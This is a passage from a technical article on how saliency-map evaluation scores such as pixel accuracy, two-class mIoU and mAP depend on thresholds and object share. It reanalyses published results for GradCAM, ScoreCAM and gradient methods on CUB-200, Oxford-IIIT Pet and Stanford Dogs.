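1. **Resize.** Chefer and colleagues used ViT-Base, which works on patches of 16×16 pixels, so their maps start with one value per patch. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.
2. **Normalise.** Many evaluations rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to 1.
3. **Threshold.** Chefer and colleagues set the threshold at the map's own mean. Every pixel above the mean counts as object and the rest count as background.
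4. **Compare.** Pixel accuracy and mIoU compare the thresholded map with the object mask. mAP uses the map as it was before step 3.

(Chefer and colleagues mention the mean only when they describe pixel accuracy. They give no threshold for mIoU, but presumably it is the same one.)

Normalising matters a lot with a fixed threshold but makes no difference when the threshold is the mean, because the mean is rescaled along with the pixel values. Suppose one pixel in a gradient map has ten times the value of any other. After rescaling, that pixel is at 1 and all the others are at 0.1 or below, so a threshold of 0.5 marks only that pixel. A threshold at the mean marks at least one pixel unless every pixel has the same value.

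Fixed thresholds are common. The InterpretDL library uses 0.25 by default, and *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) uses 0.5 for GradCAM maps. The formulas are enough to see why the choice of threshold can change the scores, but measuring how much it changes them on bird photographs requires experiments.

### The three formulas

Comparing a thresholded map with an object mask sorts the pixels into four groups. True positives (TP) are object pixels that the map marks, and false negatives (FN) are object pixels that it misses. False positives (FP) are background pixels that the map marks, and true negatives (TN) are background pixels that it leaves alone. If N is the number of pixels in the photograph, then

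pixel accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the pixels that the map and the mask both assign to a class by the pixels that at least one of them assigns to it. The two-class mIoU is the average for object and background:

IoU(object) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TN / (TN + FP + FN)

mIoU = ½ [IoU(object) + IoU]

Average precision (AP) needs two further quantities. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of marked pixels that lie on the object. Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of the object that the map marks. Start with a threshold so high that it marks nothing, then lower it one saliency value at a time and write down the precision P and the recall R at each step. AP is the average of the precisions, weighted by how much recall each step adds:

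AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, according to TorchMetrics' documentation page *average precision*. mAP is the mean of the AP values for each image, as in TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.segmentation.seg_binary_average_precision*.

Papers don't always define the scores this way. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, uses the two-class mIoU but defines pixel accuracy as TP/n, the true positives divided by all pixels. Read literally, this formula would give a perfect map of a small bird a very low accuracy. The study probably counts correct pixels of either class as true positives, which would give the usual pixel accuracy. It defines mAP as "the mean average precision of the segmentation", without specifying a class.

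### A bird of twenty pixels

In this example, a photograph has 100 pixels, the bird fills 20 of them, and the classifier uses only the 4 pixels of the head. The table compares four binary maps: a blank map, a map of exactly the head, a blob that covers the whole bird plus 20 background pixels, and an all-object map, which marks every pixel.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Pixel accuracy | Object IoU | mIoU | Object-class AP |
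|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank map | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Head only | 4 | 0 | 16 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Blob | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| All-object map | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The head map is the faithful one, but it scores lower than the blob on mIoU and AP. It scores higher on pixel accuracy only because the blob has 20 stray pixels, while the head map misses 16 pixels of bird. A blob with 15 stray pixels would score higher than the head map on all three metrics.

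Most of the head map's mIoU comes from the background. Its background IoU is 80/96 = 0.83, which contributes 0.42 of the 0.52. Its object IoU is only 0.20, the same as that of the map that marks every pixel.

The AP values depend on how the calculation treats ties. In the head map, 4 pixels have the value 1 and the other 96 have the value 0. The first threshold marks the head, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/20 = 0.2. The next value down is 0, so the second threshold marks all 96 remaining pixels at once, and precision falls to 20/100 = 0.2. AP is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. A map with the same value everywhere has only one step, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so its AP is 0.2, the object's share of the photograph.

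Real saliency maps have more than two values, which can change the scores greatly. Suppose the head has a saliency of 1, the rest of the bird 0.1 and the background 0. The mean is (4 × 1 + 16 × 0.1)/100 = 0.056, so a threshold at the mean marks the whole bird and gives perfect pixel accuracy and mIoU. AP is also perfect, because it depends only on the order of the pixels and every bird pixel ranks above every background pixel. A threshold of 0.5 marks only the head, which brings pixel accuracy back to 0.84 and mIoU back to 0.52.

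So a faithful map can still score well on some photographs if the classifier responds slightly to the rest of the bird, or if interpolation spreads some of the head's saliency over the body. But the mean threshold gives full credit by discarding the difference between saliency values of 1 and 0.1, even though that difference shows that the head is the main evidence.

### Which class does mAP cover?

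An object-class AP treats the bird pixels as the ones to find. One can also compute a background AP by replacing each saliency value s with 1 − s and treating the background pixels as the ones to find. One can then average the two APs, or put all 200 values (100 from the object layer and 100 from the background layer) into a single list and compute one AP. TorchMetrics flattens additional dimensions of its input into one, so passing it both layers together gives the single-list AP.

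The choice affects what a useless map scores, and even which map wins:

| | Object class only | Average of two APs | Single list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank map (all 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Head only | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Blob | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Averaging the two APs gives every constant map a score of 0.50, whatever the size of the bird. In the single list, a map of all zeros scores 0.74 because its 100 background values are all 1 and 80 of them are right, while a map with 0.5 everywhere scores 0.50. For yes-or-no maps, the single-list AP depends only on pixel accuracy, so the blob ties with the blank map and the head map scores higher.

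InterpretDL computes AP for the object class alone. Chefer and colleagues say their mAP uses the unthresholded map, but they don't specify whether it covers only the object class or the background too. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, and its maps had a pixel accuracy of 51.09% and an mAP of 55.68%. A map unrelated to the mask would have an mAP near 50% if the score covers both classes, and near the object's average share of the photograph if it covers only the object. Since LRP's pixel accuracy was near chance, its mAP fits a two-class score, though it would also fit an object-class score if the objects filled about half of each photograph.

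Whether an mAP of 0.55 is far above chance thus depends on how mAP is defined. For birds that fill a fifth of the frame, it is nearly three times the chance level if mAP covers only the object class, but barely above chance if mAP averages the object and background classes.

### Why mIoU is at least half of pixel accuracy

Pixel accuracy and two-class mIoU come from the same four counts, so they can't vary independently. This gives a quick check on published tables.

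The union for the object, TP + FP + FN, contains every pixel except the true negatives, so it equals N − TN. In the same way, the union for the background equals N − TP. Neither can be larger than N, and dividing by a larger number gives a smaller result:

IoU(object) = TP / (N − TN) ≥ TP / N

IoU = TN / (N − TP) ≥ TN / N

Adding the two lines gives IoU(object) + IoU ≥ (TP + TN)/N, and the right-hand side is pixel accuracy. Halving both sides gives

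mIoU ≥ ½ × pixel accuracy

When is mIoU exactly half? The first line is an equality only if TP = 0, which makes both sides zero, or if TN = 0, which makes the denominators equal. The same holds for the second line. So if the map makes any errors, equality requires that it labels no object pixel correctly or no background pixel correctly. (A map without errors scores 1 on both, provided the photograph contains both classes.)

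The blank map in the example has an accuracy of 0.80 and an mIoU of 0.40, and the all-object map has 0.20 and 0.10, so both mIoUs are half the accuracy. The head map labels only 4 object pixels correctly, but that raises its mIoU to 0.52, well above half its accuracy of 0.84.

The inequality also holds for a whole dataset, whether one averages the scores over images of equal size or computes them from the four counts summed over all images. A reader can therefore halve the accuracy in any row of a table and compare the result with the mIoU. If they match, the thresholded maps got one of the two classes entirely wrong, and the accuracy helps to identify which one. If the accuracy equals the average share of background, the maps are blank, and if it equals the average share of object, they mark everything. A map that marks only part of the background also has an mIoU of half its accuracy, but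 its accuracy is lower than a blank map's.

An mIoU slightly above half of the accuracy suggests that all or most of the maps are nearly blank. This isn't enough to judge the saliency method, because the maps may rank the pixels well and the threshold may have been too high. The mAP column can help check this, since mAP is computed from the maps before thresholding. If a table gives an mIoU below half of the accuracy, the two scores don't come from the same counts. The paper may have used different thresholds for them, or an IoU for the object alone.

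For a given accuracy a, mIoU also has a maximum of a/(2 − a), reached when half of the correctly labelled pixels are object and half are background. An accuracy of 0.80 therefore allows an mIoU of at most 0.67.

Both limits can be checked against the results in *Deep Integrated Explanations* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023), which reports the three scores for several saliency methods, five networks and three datasets. In its tables and those of Chefer and colleagues, mIoU is always at least 0.61 times the pixel accuracy, so none of the rows appears to come from a blank map, as expected with a threshold at the mean.

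But two rows exceed the ceiling. For LIFT-CAM, a relative of GradCAM, on the ConvNext network, Barkan and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.77% and an mIoU of 53.81% on ImageNet-Segmentation, where the ceiling is 46.8%. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, they report an accuracy of 63.32% and an mIoU of 48.86%, where the ceiling is 46.3%. Counts summed over a dataset can't produce these pairs, but averaging the scores of separate images can if the maps fit some photographs almost perfectly and others very badly, because the ceiling rises faster at high accuracies. A misprint would also explain them.

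### Masks that need no classifier

A more direct check is to score masks made without a classifier. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) did this in *What You See is What You Classify*, which introduces a method that trains a second network to produce masks for a classifier. They compared this method with five others on 210 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 1,000 from COCO, two collections of everyday scenes. They also scored the human annotation and three uniform masks, with every value set to 0, 0.5 or 1.

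Their scores skip the threshold. Accuracy is one minus the average difference between the map and the human mask. For IoU, they take the smaller of the two values at each pixel as the intersection and the larger as the union, and they compute it for the object only. These are the results, in percent, with a VGG-16 classifier:

| | VOC accuracy | VOC IoU | COCO accuracy | COCO IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
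| All 0 | 66.29 | 0 | 70.39 | 0 |
| All 0.5 | 50.00 | 23.42 | 50.00 | 20.87 |
| All 1 | 33.71 | 33.71 | 29.61 | 29.61 |
| GradCAM | 70.53 | 28.78 | 66.31 | 25.63 |
| RISE | 56.98 | 28.62 | 52.35 | 25.50 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 63.91 | 34.95 | 57.01 | 29.23 |
| iGOS++ | 70.17 | 24.05 | 68.70 | 20.35 |
| RTIS (adapted) | 59.63 | 39.94 | 39.18 | 31.16 |
| Stalder and colleagues' method | 74.60 | 38.04 | 69.90 | 31.59 |

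On VOC, the mask of all ones has a higher IoU than GradCAM, RISE and iGOS++. On COCO, the blank mask has a higher accuracy than all six methods. Both results also hold for the second classifier, a ResNet-50, where the mask of all ones also has a higher COCO IoU than Stalder and colleagues' own method (29.61 versus 27.42).

Stalder and colleagues warn that some scores may favour very small masks and others very large ones. IoU is their example of a score that favours large masks. Their example for small masks is a saliency score that combines the size of the mask with the classifier's confidence in the masked photograph:

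log(max(area, 0.05)) − log(confidence)

Lower is better, so a tiny mask that preserves some of the classifier's confidence scores very well. With the VGG-16 on VOC, the human annotation scores −0.98, worse than GradCAM (−1.41) and iGOS++ (−1.88). This score is closer to a measure of faithfulness than IoU is, since it involves the classifier, and a map of the beak alone could do well on it.

Whether a score favours large or small masks also depends on its definition. The all-ones row gives the average share of the photograph that the objects fill, which is 33.71% on VOC. This implies a two-class mIoU of 33.1% for a blank mask and 16.9% for an all-object mask on the same photographs. Object-only IoU reverses this order, with 0 for the blank mask and 33.71% for the all-object mask. A claim that a method beats a trivial baseline on "IoU" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which IoU was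 used.

Rows like these take almost no work to add, because they need only the average object share. A blob in the centre of the frame would be a harder baseline to beat, but Stalder and colleagues didn't include one.

### Why researchers use masks anyway

Researchers who use these scores know that an object mask doesn't show what the classifier used. Chefer and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether a map should show all of an object's pixels or only the sparse locations that make the predicted label score highest. They leave the question open and aim for good results on the field's accepted benchmarks. Barkan and colleagues state that better segmentation doesn't necessarily imply better explanation, but they report the scores for completeness and because earlier papers did. Stalder and colleagues concede that the evidence may be a face rather than a whole body, but argue that combining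 several scores still allows a standardised assessment.

Mask scoring also takes less computation than a removal test. Once the maps exist, it only involves counting and sorting pixels, while a removal test has to run the classifier on many altered copies of every photograph. Mask scoring avoids the unfamiliar images that removal tests produce, and it is easy to repeat. According to a copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, a single command in Chefer and colleagues' code reruns the segmentation test on a file of masks that anyone can download.

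Masks can also help researchers find maps that miss the object without inspecting every map. Moayeri and colleagues built RIVAL10 partly for this purpose. It contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with masks for the object and for 18 attributes, such as beaks and wings. They computed GradCAM maps and ranked the photographs by how much more saliency fell on the object than on the background. Among the lowest-ranked were ships with saliency on the water, and birds with saliency on branches and feeders. They treated low scores as reasons to investigate the classifier, which is a sound use of masks as long as another test follows.

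Stalder and colleagues describe a photograph of a train for which all the methods they compared marked the tracks. They think the classifier had learned to rely on tracks, since most training photographs of trains show them. If so, the tracks belong on the map, and blaming the saliency method for a low score would have hidden what the classifier had learned.

Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, tried using saliency maps to train segmentation networks on CUB-200-2011 and other datasets. They report that the maps often cover incomplete or spurious regions. This is a problem for segmentation, but a map that covers only part of the object may still be faithful to the model.

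Chefer and colleagues' own results provide some evidence that the mask scores track faithfulness, at least roughly. They also ran a removal test on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, in which they blacked out pixels from the most salient to the least and measured the classifier's average accuracy along the way. A lower average means that the pixels the map ranked as most salient mattered more to the classifier.

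| Method (on ViT-Base) | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP | Accuracy during removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 79.70 | 61.95 | 86.03 | 17.03 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 57.94 | 84.67 | 19.64 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 55.42 | 84.76 | 20.05 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 46.37 | 80.24 | 23.99 |
| GradCAM | 64.44 | 40.82 | 71.60 | 34.06 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 32.89 | 55.68 | 41.94 |

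The order by mIoU is the same as the order in the removal test. This is a real point in favour of masks. If a classifier for everyday categories mostly relies on the object, a map that scatters its saliency over the background will tend to fail both tests, and the mask test finds this out at a fraction of the cost. (GradCAM's low rank applies to transformers, where Chefer and colleagues had to adapt it to an attention layer.)

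The agreement is less reliable for methods that are close together. Barkan and colleagues tested GradCAM and GradCAM++ on three convolutional networks, and GradCAM++ had the higher mIoU in all nine combinations of network and dataset. They also ran four tests that remove or reveal pixels, including Insertion and Deletion, on each network. GradCAM did better in eleven of these twelve comparisons. The differences are small, often a few tenths of a point, and they give no error margins for these results. But the pattern is consistent with GradCAM++ highlighting a wider area than GradCAM, since the classifier doesn't seem to need the extra pixels.

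Masks may be even less informative for comparing classifiers. Moayeri and colleagues used their object masks to add noise to either the object or the background, and measured the accuracy of many networks in both conditions. Let a(bg) be the accuracy with a noisy background, a(fg) the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā the average of the two. They define relative foreground sensitivity as

RFS = [a(bg) − a(fg)] / [2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)]

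The denominator is the largest possible gap at that average accuracy, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A network that is 90% accurate with noise on the background and 70% accurate with noise on the object has an RFS of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

RFS differed greatly between networks. ResNets trained to withstand adversarial noise had the lowest values, far below those of ordinary ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues also thresholded the GradCAM maps at 0.5 and computed their IoU with the object masks, but the average IoU was similar for all the networks. The overlap alone would suggest that these networks use the background to about the same extent, while their accuracy under noise suggests that they don't. RFS isn't a perfect measure of what a network relies on either, because noise makes photographs unfamiliar.

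## Six methods scored on birds, pets and dogs

*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* contains overlap scores for all six methods on all three datasets. It covers three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that works on patches of 32×32 pixels. Each backbone has scores for both ordinary training and S-IB training. The scores below are all for ordinary training. These classifiers are reasonably accurate, with ResNet-50 correctly classifying 75.63% of the birds, 91.93% of the pets and 81.15% of the dogs.

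The S-IB paper refers to "standard evaluation protocols" and describes the scores as "computed against ground-truth bounding box annotations". It doesn't give the threshold, the normalisation of the maps or the layer used for the CAM methods, and each of these can change the scores a lot. The scores also have no error margins, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two methods may be noise.

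These are the results for the ResNet-50, in percent:

| | CUB accuracy | CUB mIoU | CUB mAP | Pet accuracy | Pet mIoU | Pet mAP | Dogs accuracy | Dogs mIoU | Dogs mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | 77.39 | 38.87 | 49.51 | 59.08 | 29.66 | 67.27 | 27.73 | 13.94 | 85.92 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 77.38 | 38.82 | 58.56 | 59.05 | 29.60 | 61.31 | 27.72 | 13.86 | 87.01 |
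| Integrated Gradients | 78.21 | 40.97 | 56.49 | 59.06 | 29.62 | 64.86 | 27.67 | 13.92 | 86.32 |
| GradCAM | 77.10 | 53.80 | 52.84 | 70.72 | 52.09 | 71.42 | 59.19 | 41.79 | 91.21 |
| GradCAM++ | 75.43 | 55.00 | 62.06 | 71.71 | 53.34 | 73.44 | 60.67 | 43.14 | 91.43 |
| ScoreCAM | 75.31 | 54.95 | 63.40 | 73.01 | 54.72 | 75.14 | 60.01 | 42.59 | 91.25 |
| *Blank map* | 78 | 39 | 22 | 59 | 29.5 | 41 | 28 | 14 | 72 |
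| *All-object map* | 22 | 11 | 22 | 41 | 20.5 | 41 | 72 | 36 | 72 |

(The two rows in italics aren't in the S-IB paper. They follow from the formulas for two-class mIoU and object-class AP, using the object shares derived below.)

On CUB-200, Integrated Gradients has the highest pixel accuracy, GradCAM++ the highest mIoU and ScoreCAM the highest mAP.

### Maps with almost nothing on them

Plain saliency's mIoU is very close to half its pixel accuracy on every dataset. On CUB-200, the mIoU is 38.87, and half the accuracy of 77.39 is 38.70. The corresponding pairs are 29.66 and 29.54 on Oxford-IIIT Pet, and 13.94 and 13.87 on Stanford Dogs. Guided Backpropagation's mIoU is even closer to half its accuracy, and is exactly half on Stanford Dogs. An mIoU this close to half the accuracy means that the thresholded maps get almost all of one class wrong, so they mark either almost nothing or almost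 everything.

The mAP makes it very unlikely that the maps marked everything. If they had, their accuracy would equal the object's share of the photograph, so birds would fill 77% of the image area in CUB-200. A map with the same value everywhere would then have an object-class AP of 77%, and plain saliency, with an mAP of 49.51%, would rank pixels far worse than chance. If the maps are nearly blank, birds fill about 22% of the area, and the same mAP is well above chance.

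The other backbones show the same pattern. Plain saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients have 36 pairs of accuracy and mIoU across the three datasets and four backbones. In 35 of them, the mIoU is within 0.7 points of half the accuracy. The exception is Integrated Gradients on CUB-200 with the ResNet-50, where the mIoU is 1.9 points above half the accuracy. The accuracies also barely depend on the method or the network, ranging from 77.38 to 78.37 on CUB-200, from 59.04 to 59.19 on Oxford-IIIT Pet and from 26.99 to 27.93 on Stanford Dogs. One would expect such stable numbers if they mostly reflected the annotations and the maps contributed almost nothing.

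The two scores even allow an estimate of how many object pixels the maps mark. Let TP and TN now be shares of all pixels, so that they add up to the accuracy a. The errors, FP and FN, make up the remaining 1 − a, which gives

IoU(object) = TP / (1 − a + TP)

IoU = TN / (1 − a + TN)

The mIoU is the average of these two, which gives two equations in two unknowns. Solving them for plain saliency on CUB-200 with the ResNet-50 gives TP = 0.0008, or about 42 pixels in a 224×224 photograph where the bird covers roughly 11,000. Integrated Gradients is the exception and marks about 4% of the bird.

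All this is inferred from the published numbers and assumes that mIoU is the average of the object and background IoUs. The S-IB paper doesn't define mIoU, but if it were the IoU of the object alone, it would be a strange coincidence for 35 of the 36 values to be half the accuracy. The pixel estimates also assume that counts are summed over the whole dataset, so they are only approximate if the paper computes scores per photograph and then averages them.

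The most likely cause is a high fixed threshold, which removes nearly everything from a scattered gradient map but much less from the smooth blobs that CAM methods produce. A threshold at the map's mean would almost certainly have marked far more than 42 pixels of a bird.

This makes the mIoU column a poor way to compare gradient methods with CAM methods. On CUB-200, GradCAM beats Guided Backpropagation by 15 points of mIoU, but Guided Backpropagation is ahead by almost 6 points in mAP, which needs no threshold.

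### How much of the photograph counts as animal

A blank map's pixel accuracy equals the background's share of the photograph, so the scores of the nearly blank maps imply that the object fills about 22% of the photograph on CUB-200, 41% on Oxford-IIIT Pet and 72% on Stanford Dogs. Comparing these shares with the annotations can help identify which annotation was used for scoring.

The scores on **CUB-200** probably come from masks, despite the paper's description. The dataset has both masks and boxes. According to *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections*, half of the boxes cover more than 40% of the image. For all the boxes to average 22%, the other half would have to average less than 4%, which is hard to believe for this dataset. An average of 22% is plausible for the masks, because a bird leaves much of its box empty.

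On **Oxford-IIIT Pet**, the match is closer. *Segmentation Overview*, a page of statistics on the dataset's trimaps, gives an average of 30.0% foreground and 11.8% border. These add up to 41.8%, within a point of the implied 41%. Counting the border as background would give 30%, and ignoring it would give 34%, so the evaluation seems to have used the trimaps and counted the border as animal. The head boxes from Parkhi and colleagues would have to be about as large as the whole animal to average 41%.

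**Stanford Dogs** is less clear. An average of 72% suggests that the masks are the bounding boxes Khosla and colleagues released, since a dog never fills its whole box. But 72% is high even for boxes. The dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the object occupies 35.8% of the image in the average category.

Dogs may fill more of the frame than most objects. Cropping could also have raised their share. A common preparation method shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224×224 square. This keeps 57% of the area of a 500×375 photograph, so a box that covered 41% of the original could cover 71% of the square. However, the same crop would also have raised the share on Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the implied share matches the uncropped trimaps. Cropping can be the explanation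 only if the evaluation treated the two datasets differently, or if the match on Oxford-IIIT Pet is a coincidence.

If the dog scores use boxes, even a perfect outline would score badly. Suppose a dog fills 60% of its box, and the box fills 72% of the photograph. A map that traces the dog exactly would miss the rest of the box, which is 29% of the photograph, so its pixel accuracy would be 71%, compared with 72% for a map that marks every pixel as object.

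This also means that scores aren't comparable between the datasets. GradCAM's mIoU is 12 points higher on CUB-200 than on Stanford Dogs, but the CUB-200 score measures how well the map matches a bird's outline, while the Stanford Dogs score probably measures how well it fills a rectangle.

### Maps that need no classifier

On CUB-200 with the ResNet-50, a blank map has a pixel accuracy of about 78%, which is higher than GradCAM (77.10%), GradCAM++ (75.43%) and ScoreCAM (75.31%).

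The equations above roughly explain why GradCAM scores lower than a map that marks nothing. They give a TP of 11.5% of all pixels and a TN of 65.6%. If birds fill 22% of the image area, GradCAM marks about 24% of the pixels and covers about half of the bird, but slightly more than half of what it marks is background. Compared with the blank map, it gains 11.5 points for the bird pixels it finds and loses 12.4 points for the background it marks.

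Some of that spill is unavoidable if the maps come from the ResNet's last layer. That layer divides the photograph into 49 cells, so 24% of the photograph is only about 12 cells, too few to follow the outline of a bird.

Two-class mIoU ranks GradCAM above the blank map, 53.80 to 39, because finding half of the bird raises the object's IoU from 0 to 0.33. Pixel accuracy is the worse score here, since it ranks a map with no information above one that finds half of the bird.

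On Stanford Dogs, the all-object baseline has a pixel accuracy of 72%, well above all six methods on all four backbones. The best method with the ResNet-50 is GradCAM++ at 60.67%, and the highest value on any backbone is 61.67%, for ScoreCAM with the ResNet-18.

GradCAM's errors on the dogs differ from those on the birds. The same calculation suggests that, with the ResNet-50, it marks about 37% of the photograph and that 93% of the marked pixels are inside the annotated area. It scores badly because it leaves out more than half of that area, and the score counts every omission as an error. A faithful map could produce this result if the classifier recognises a breed by its face.

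The CAM methods look better by mIoU on Stanford Dogs, at least with the ResNet-50, where all three beat the all-object map's 36. With the DenseNet-121, GradCAM (35.42) and ScoreCAM (35.79) fall just short of that score, and GradCAM++ (36.40) is barely above it.

Oxford-IIIT Pet is the only one of the three datasets where the CAM methods with the ResNet-50 beat both the blank map and the all-object map on both scores. Their accuracy is 71% to 73%, compared with 59% for the blank map, and their mIoU is above 52. The object share is closest to half in this dataset, so neither uninformative map scores very high.

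### Why an mAP of 91 on dogs is less impressive than it looks

All six methods score highest on Stanford Dogs, with an mAP between 86% and 91%, compared with 50% to 63% on CUB-200. But the chance level, which equals the object's share of the image, is about 72% for the dogs and 22% for the birds. GradCAM is 19 points above chance on Stanford Dogs and 31 points above it on CUB-200.

This comparison assumes that mAP covers only the object class. The S-IB paper doesn't state this, but its results fit that reading much better than an average over both classes, which would put the chance level at 50% on every dataset. GradCAM with the ViT-B/32, whose maps are very poor, has an mAP of 34.79% on CUB-200, 44.57% on Oxford-IIIT Pet and 73.06% on Stanford Dogs. These values rise with the object share, and the last two are close to it. On Stanford Dogs, a uniform grey square would score only about one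 point lower than GradCAM.

The effect is just as strong for maps that contain information. Suppose a yes-or-no map marks half of the animal and an eighth of the background. If the animal fills 22% of the photograph, 53% of the marked pixels are on the animal, and the AP is 38%. If the animal fills 72%, 91% of the marked pixels are on it, and the AP is 82%. The map separates animal from background equally well in both cases.

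One could correct for this by measuring how much of the distance between chance and 100% a method covers. By that measure GradCAM does better on the dogs (69%) than on the birds (40%), so its dog maps aren't necessarily worse. But the correction removes only part of the advantage that large animals give, since the yes-or-no map in the example still covers more of the distance when the animal is large (34% instead of 20%).

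High chance levels also shrink the differences between methods. The six methods span 14 points of mAP on CUB-200 with the ResNet-50 and less than 6 on Stanford Dogs. The three CAM methods are within 0.22 points of each other on Stanford Dogs, too close to rank without repeated training runs.

### A different backbone, a different order

These are the mIoU scores on CUB-200 for all four backbones:

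| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | 39.38 | 38.87 | 39.33 | 39.79 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 39.26 | 38.82 | 39.20 | 39.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.37 | 40.97 | 39.36 | 39.61 |
| GradCAM | 58.24 | 53.80 | 59.97 | 36.32 |
| GradCAM++ | 57.81 | 55.00 | 59.91 | 35.85 |
| ScoreCAM | 58.74 | 54.95 | 58.11 | 54.35 |

Each of the CAM methods ranks first on at least one backbone. GradCAM is best with the DenseNet-121 but fifth with the ViT-B/32, where it scores below three methods whose maps are nearly blank. Someone who tested only the ResNet-50 might recommend GradCAM++ for a transformer, where it is the worst of the six methods.

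Weaker classification alone doesn't explain GradCAM's drop from 53.80 to 36.32. The ViT-B/32 and the ResNet-18 classify almost the same share of birds correctly (69.34% and 69.15%), yet GradCAM scores 58.24 with the ResNet-18. A coarser grid doesn't explain the drop either, because 32×32 patches give 7×7 cells at the usual input size, the same as the last layer of a ResNet.

The choice of layer may matter more. A standard vision transformer computes its logits from one extra token, the class token, rather than from an average over the patches. After the last attention layer, the patches no longer affect the logits, so their gradients are zero and GradCAM can't use them. The user has to choose an earlier layer, where the gradients may be a poor guide to which patches matter. ScoreCAM, which doesn't use gradients, still gets 54.35 on the birds. This suggests that the gradient weights are the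 problem, but the results on the other datasets are less consistent with that explanation. On Stanford Dogs, ScoreCAM's mIoU with the ViT-B/32 is only 18.99, lower than GradCAM's 22.48.

On the birds, the transformer's GradCAM maps are less accurate than chance. By the same calculation as before, they mark about 19% of the photograph, and only about a sixth of the marked pixels are on the bird, compared with 22% for pixels chosen at random. As with the brain tumours, we can't tell from the overlap score whether the network uses the background or GradCAM misrepresents what the network uses.

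Plain saliency and Guided Backpropagation are practically the same method with the ViT-B/32. Their scores differ by at most 0.03 points across all three measures and three datasets, as expected if the transformer uses GELU units. With the ResNet-50, their mAP on CUB-200 differs by 9 points.

### GradCAM at 0.54 and at 0.16

Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Lattice Adapter*, also scored GradCAM on CUB-200 and got a mean IoU of 0.161. The S-IB paper's value for the ResNet-50 is 53.80%, or 0.538. A reader comparing the two values might conclude that one is wrong.

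Much of the gap comes from the definition of mean IoU. Hirano and colleagues compute the IoU between the map and the bird mask for each photograph, then average over the photographs, without counting the background as a class. Their score of 0.000 for LRP supports this reading, because a blank map would get 0.000 for the object alone but about 0.39 under the two-class definition.

The S-IB scores can be converted roughly to the same scale, because the equations above also give the IoU of the bird alone:

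| | ResNet-50, two-class | ResNet-50, bird only | ViT-B/32, two-class | ViT-B/32, bird only | Hirano and colleagues, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.161 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.160 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.062 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.038 |

On this scale, 0.161 no longer looks unusual, because it lies between GradCAM's values for the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/32. The conversion also makes the blank maps much easier to spot. Guided Backpropagation's 0.39, which could be mistaken for a mediocre result, becomes an IoU below 0.01.

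The networks differ too. Hirano and colleagues used the ViT-B/16 image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. They resized the photographs to 384×384 pixels, so 16×16 patches give a 24×24 grid instead of a 7×7 one. They also don't state their threshold. Any of these differences could explain why their GradCAM score is twice that of the ViT-B/32 and their ScoreCAM score about half, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which do.

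Hirano and colleagues ran five trials per method on CUB-200, with a standard deviation of 0.026 for GradCAM and 0.032 for ScoreCAM. If the S-IB scores vary by even a fraction of that, GradCAM++ (55.00) and ScoreCAM (54.95) are too close to rank on the ResNet-50.

In the same trials, GradCAM and ScoreCAM tied on IoU, but ScoreCAM did clearly better on Insertion and Deletion, which involve the classifier. Its Insertion score was 0.604 against GradCAM's 0.430, and its Deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.091 against 0.209. Part of its lead may again come from how it chooses its weights.

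Hirano and colleagues' own method trains an additional module that produces the map along with the prediction. They found that the module tended to mark regions that were too small. To correct this, they froze the module in every other epoch (one pass through the training photographs) and used a map of all ones in its place. This raised the IoU from 0.495 to 0.693, and in their example the map grew from covering parts of the bird to covering the whole bird. The Insertion score minus the Deletion score was 0.702 without this change and 0.697 with it, a difference well within the noise. The larger maps matched the masks much better, but by this test they were no better at picking out the pixels that the classification depended on.

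## Choosing the threshold on CUB-200

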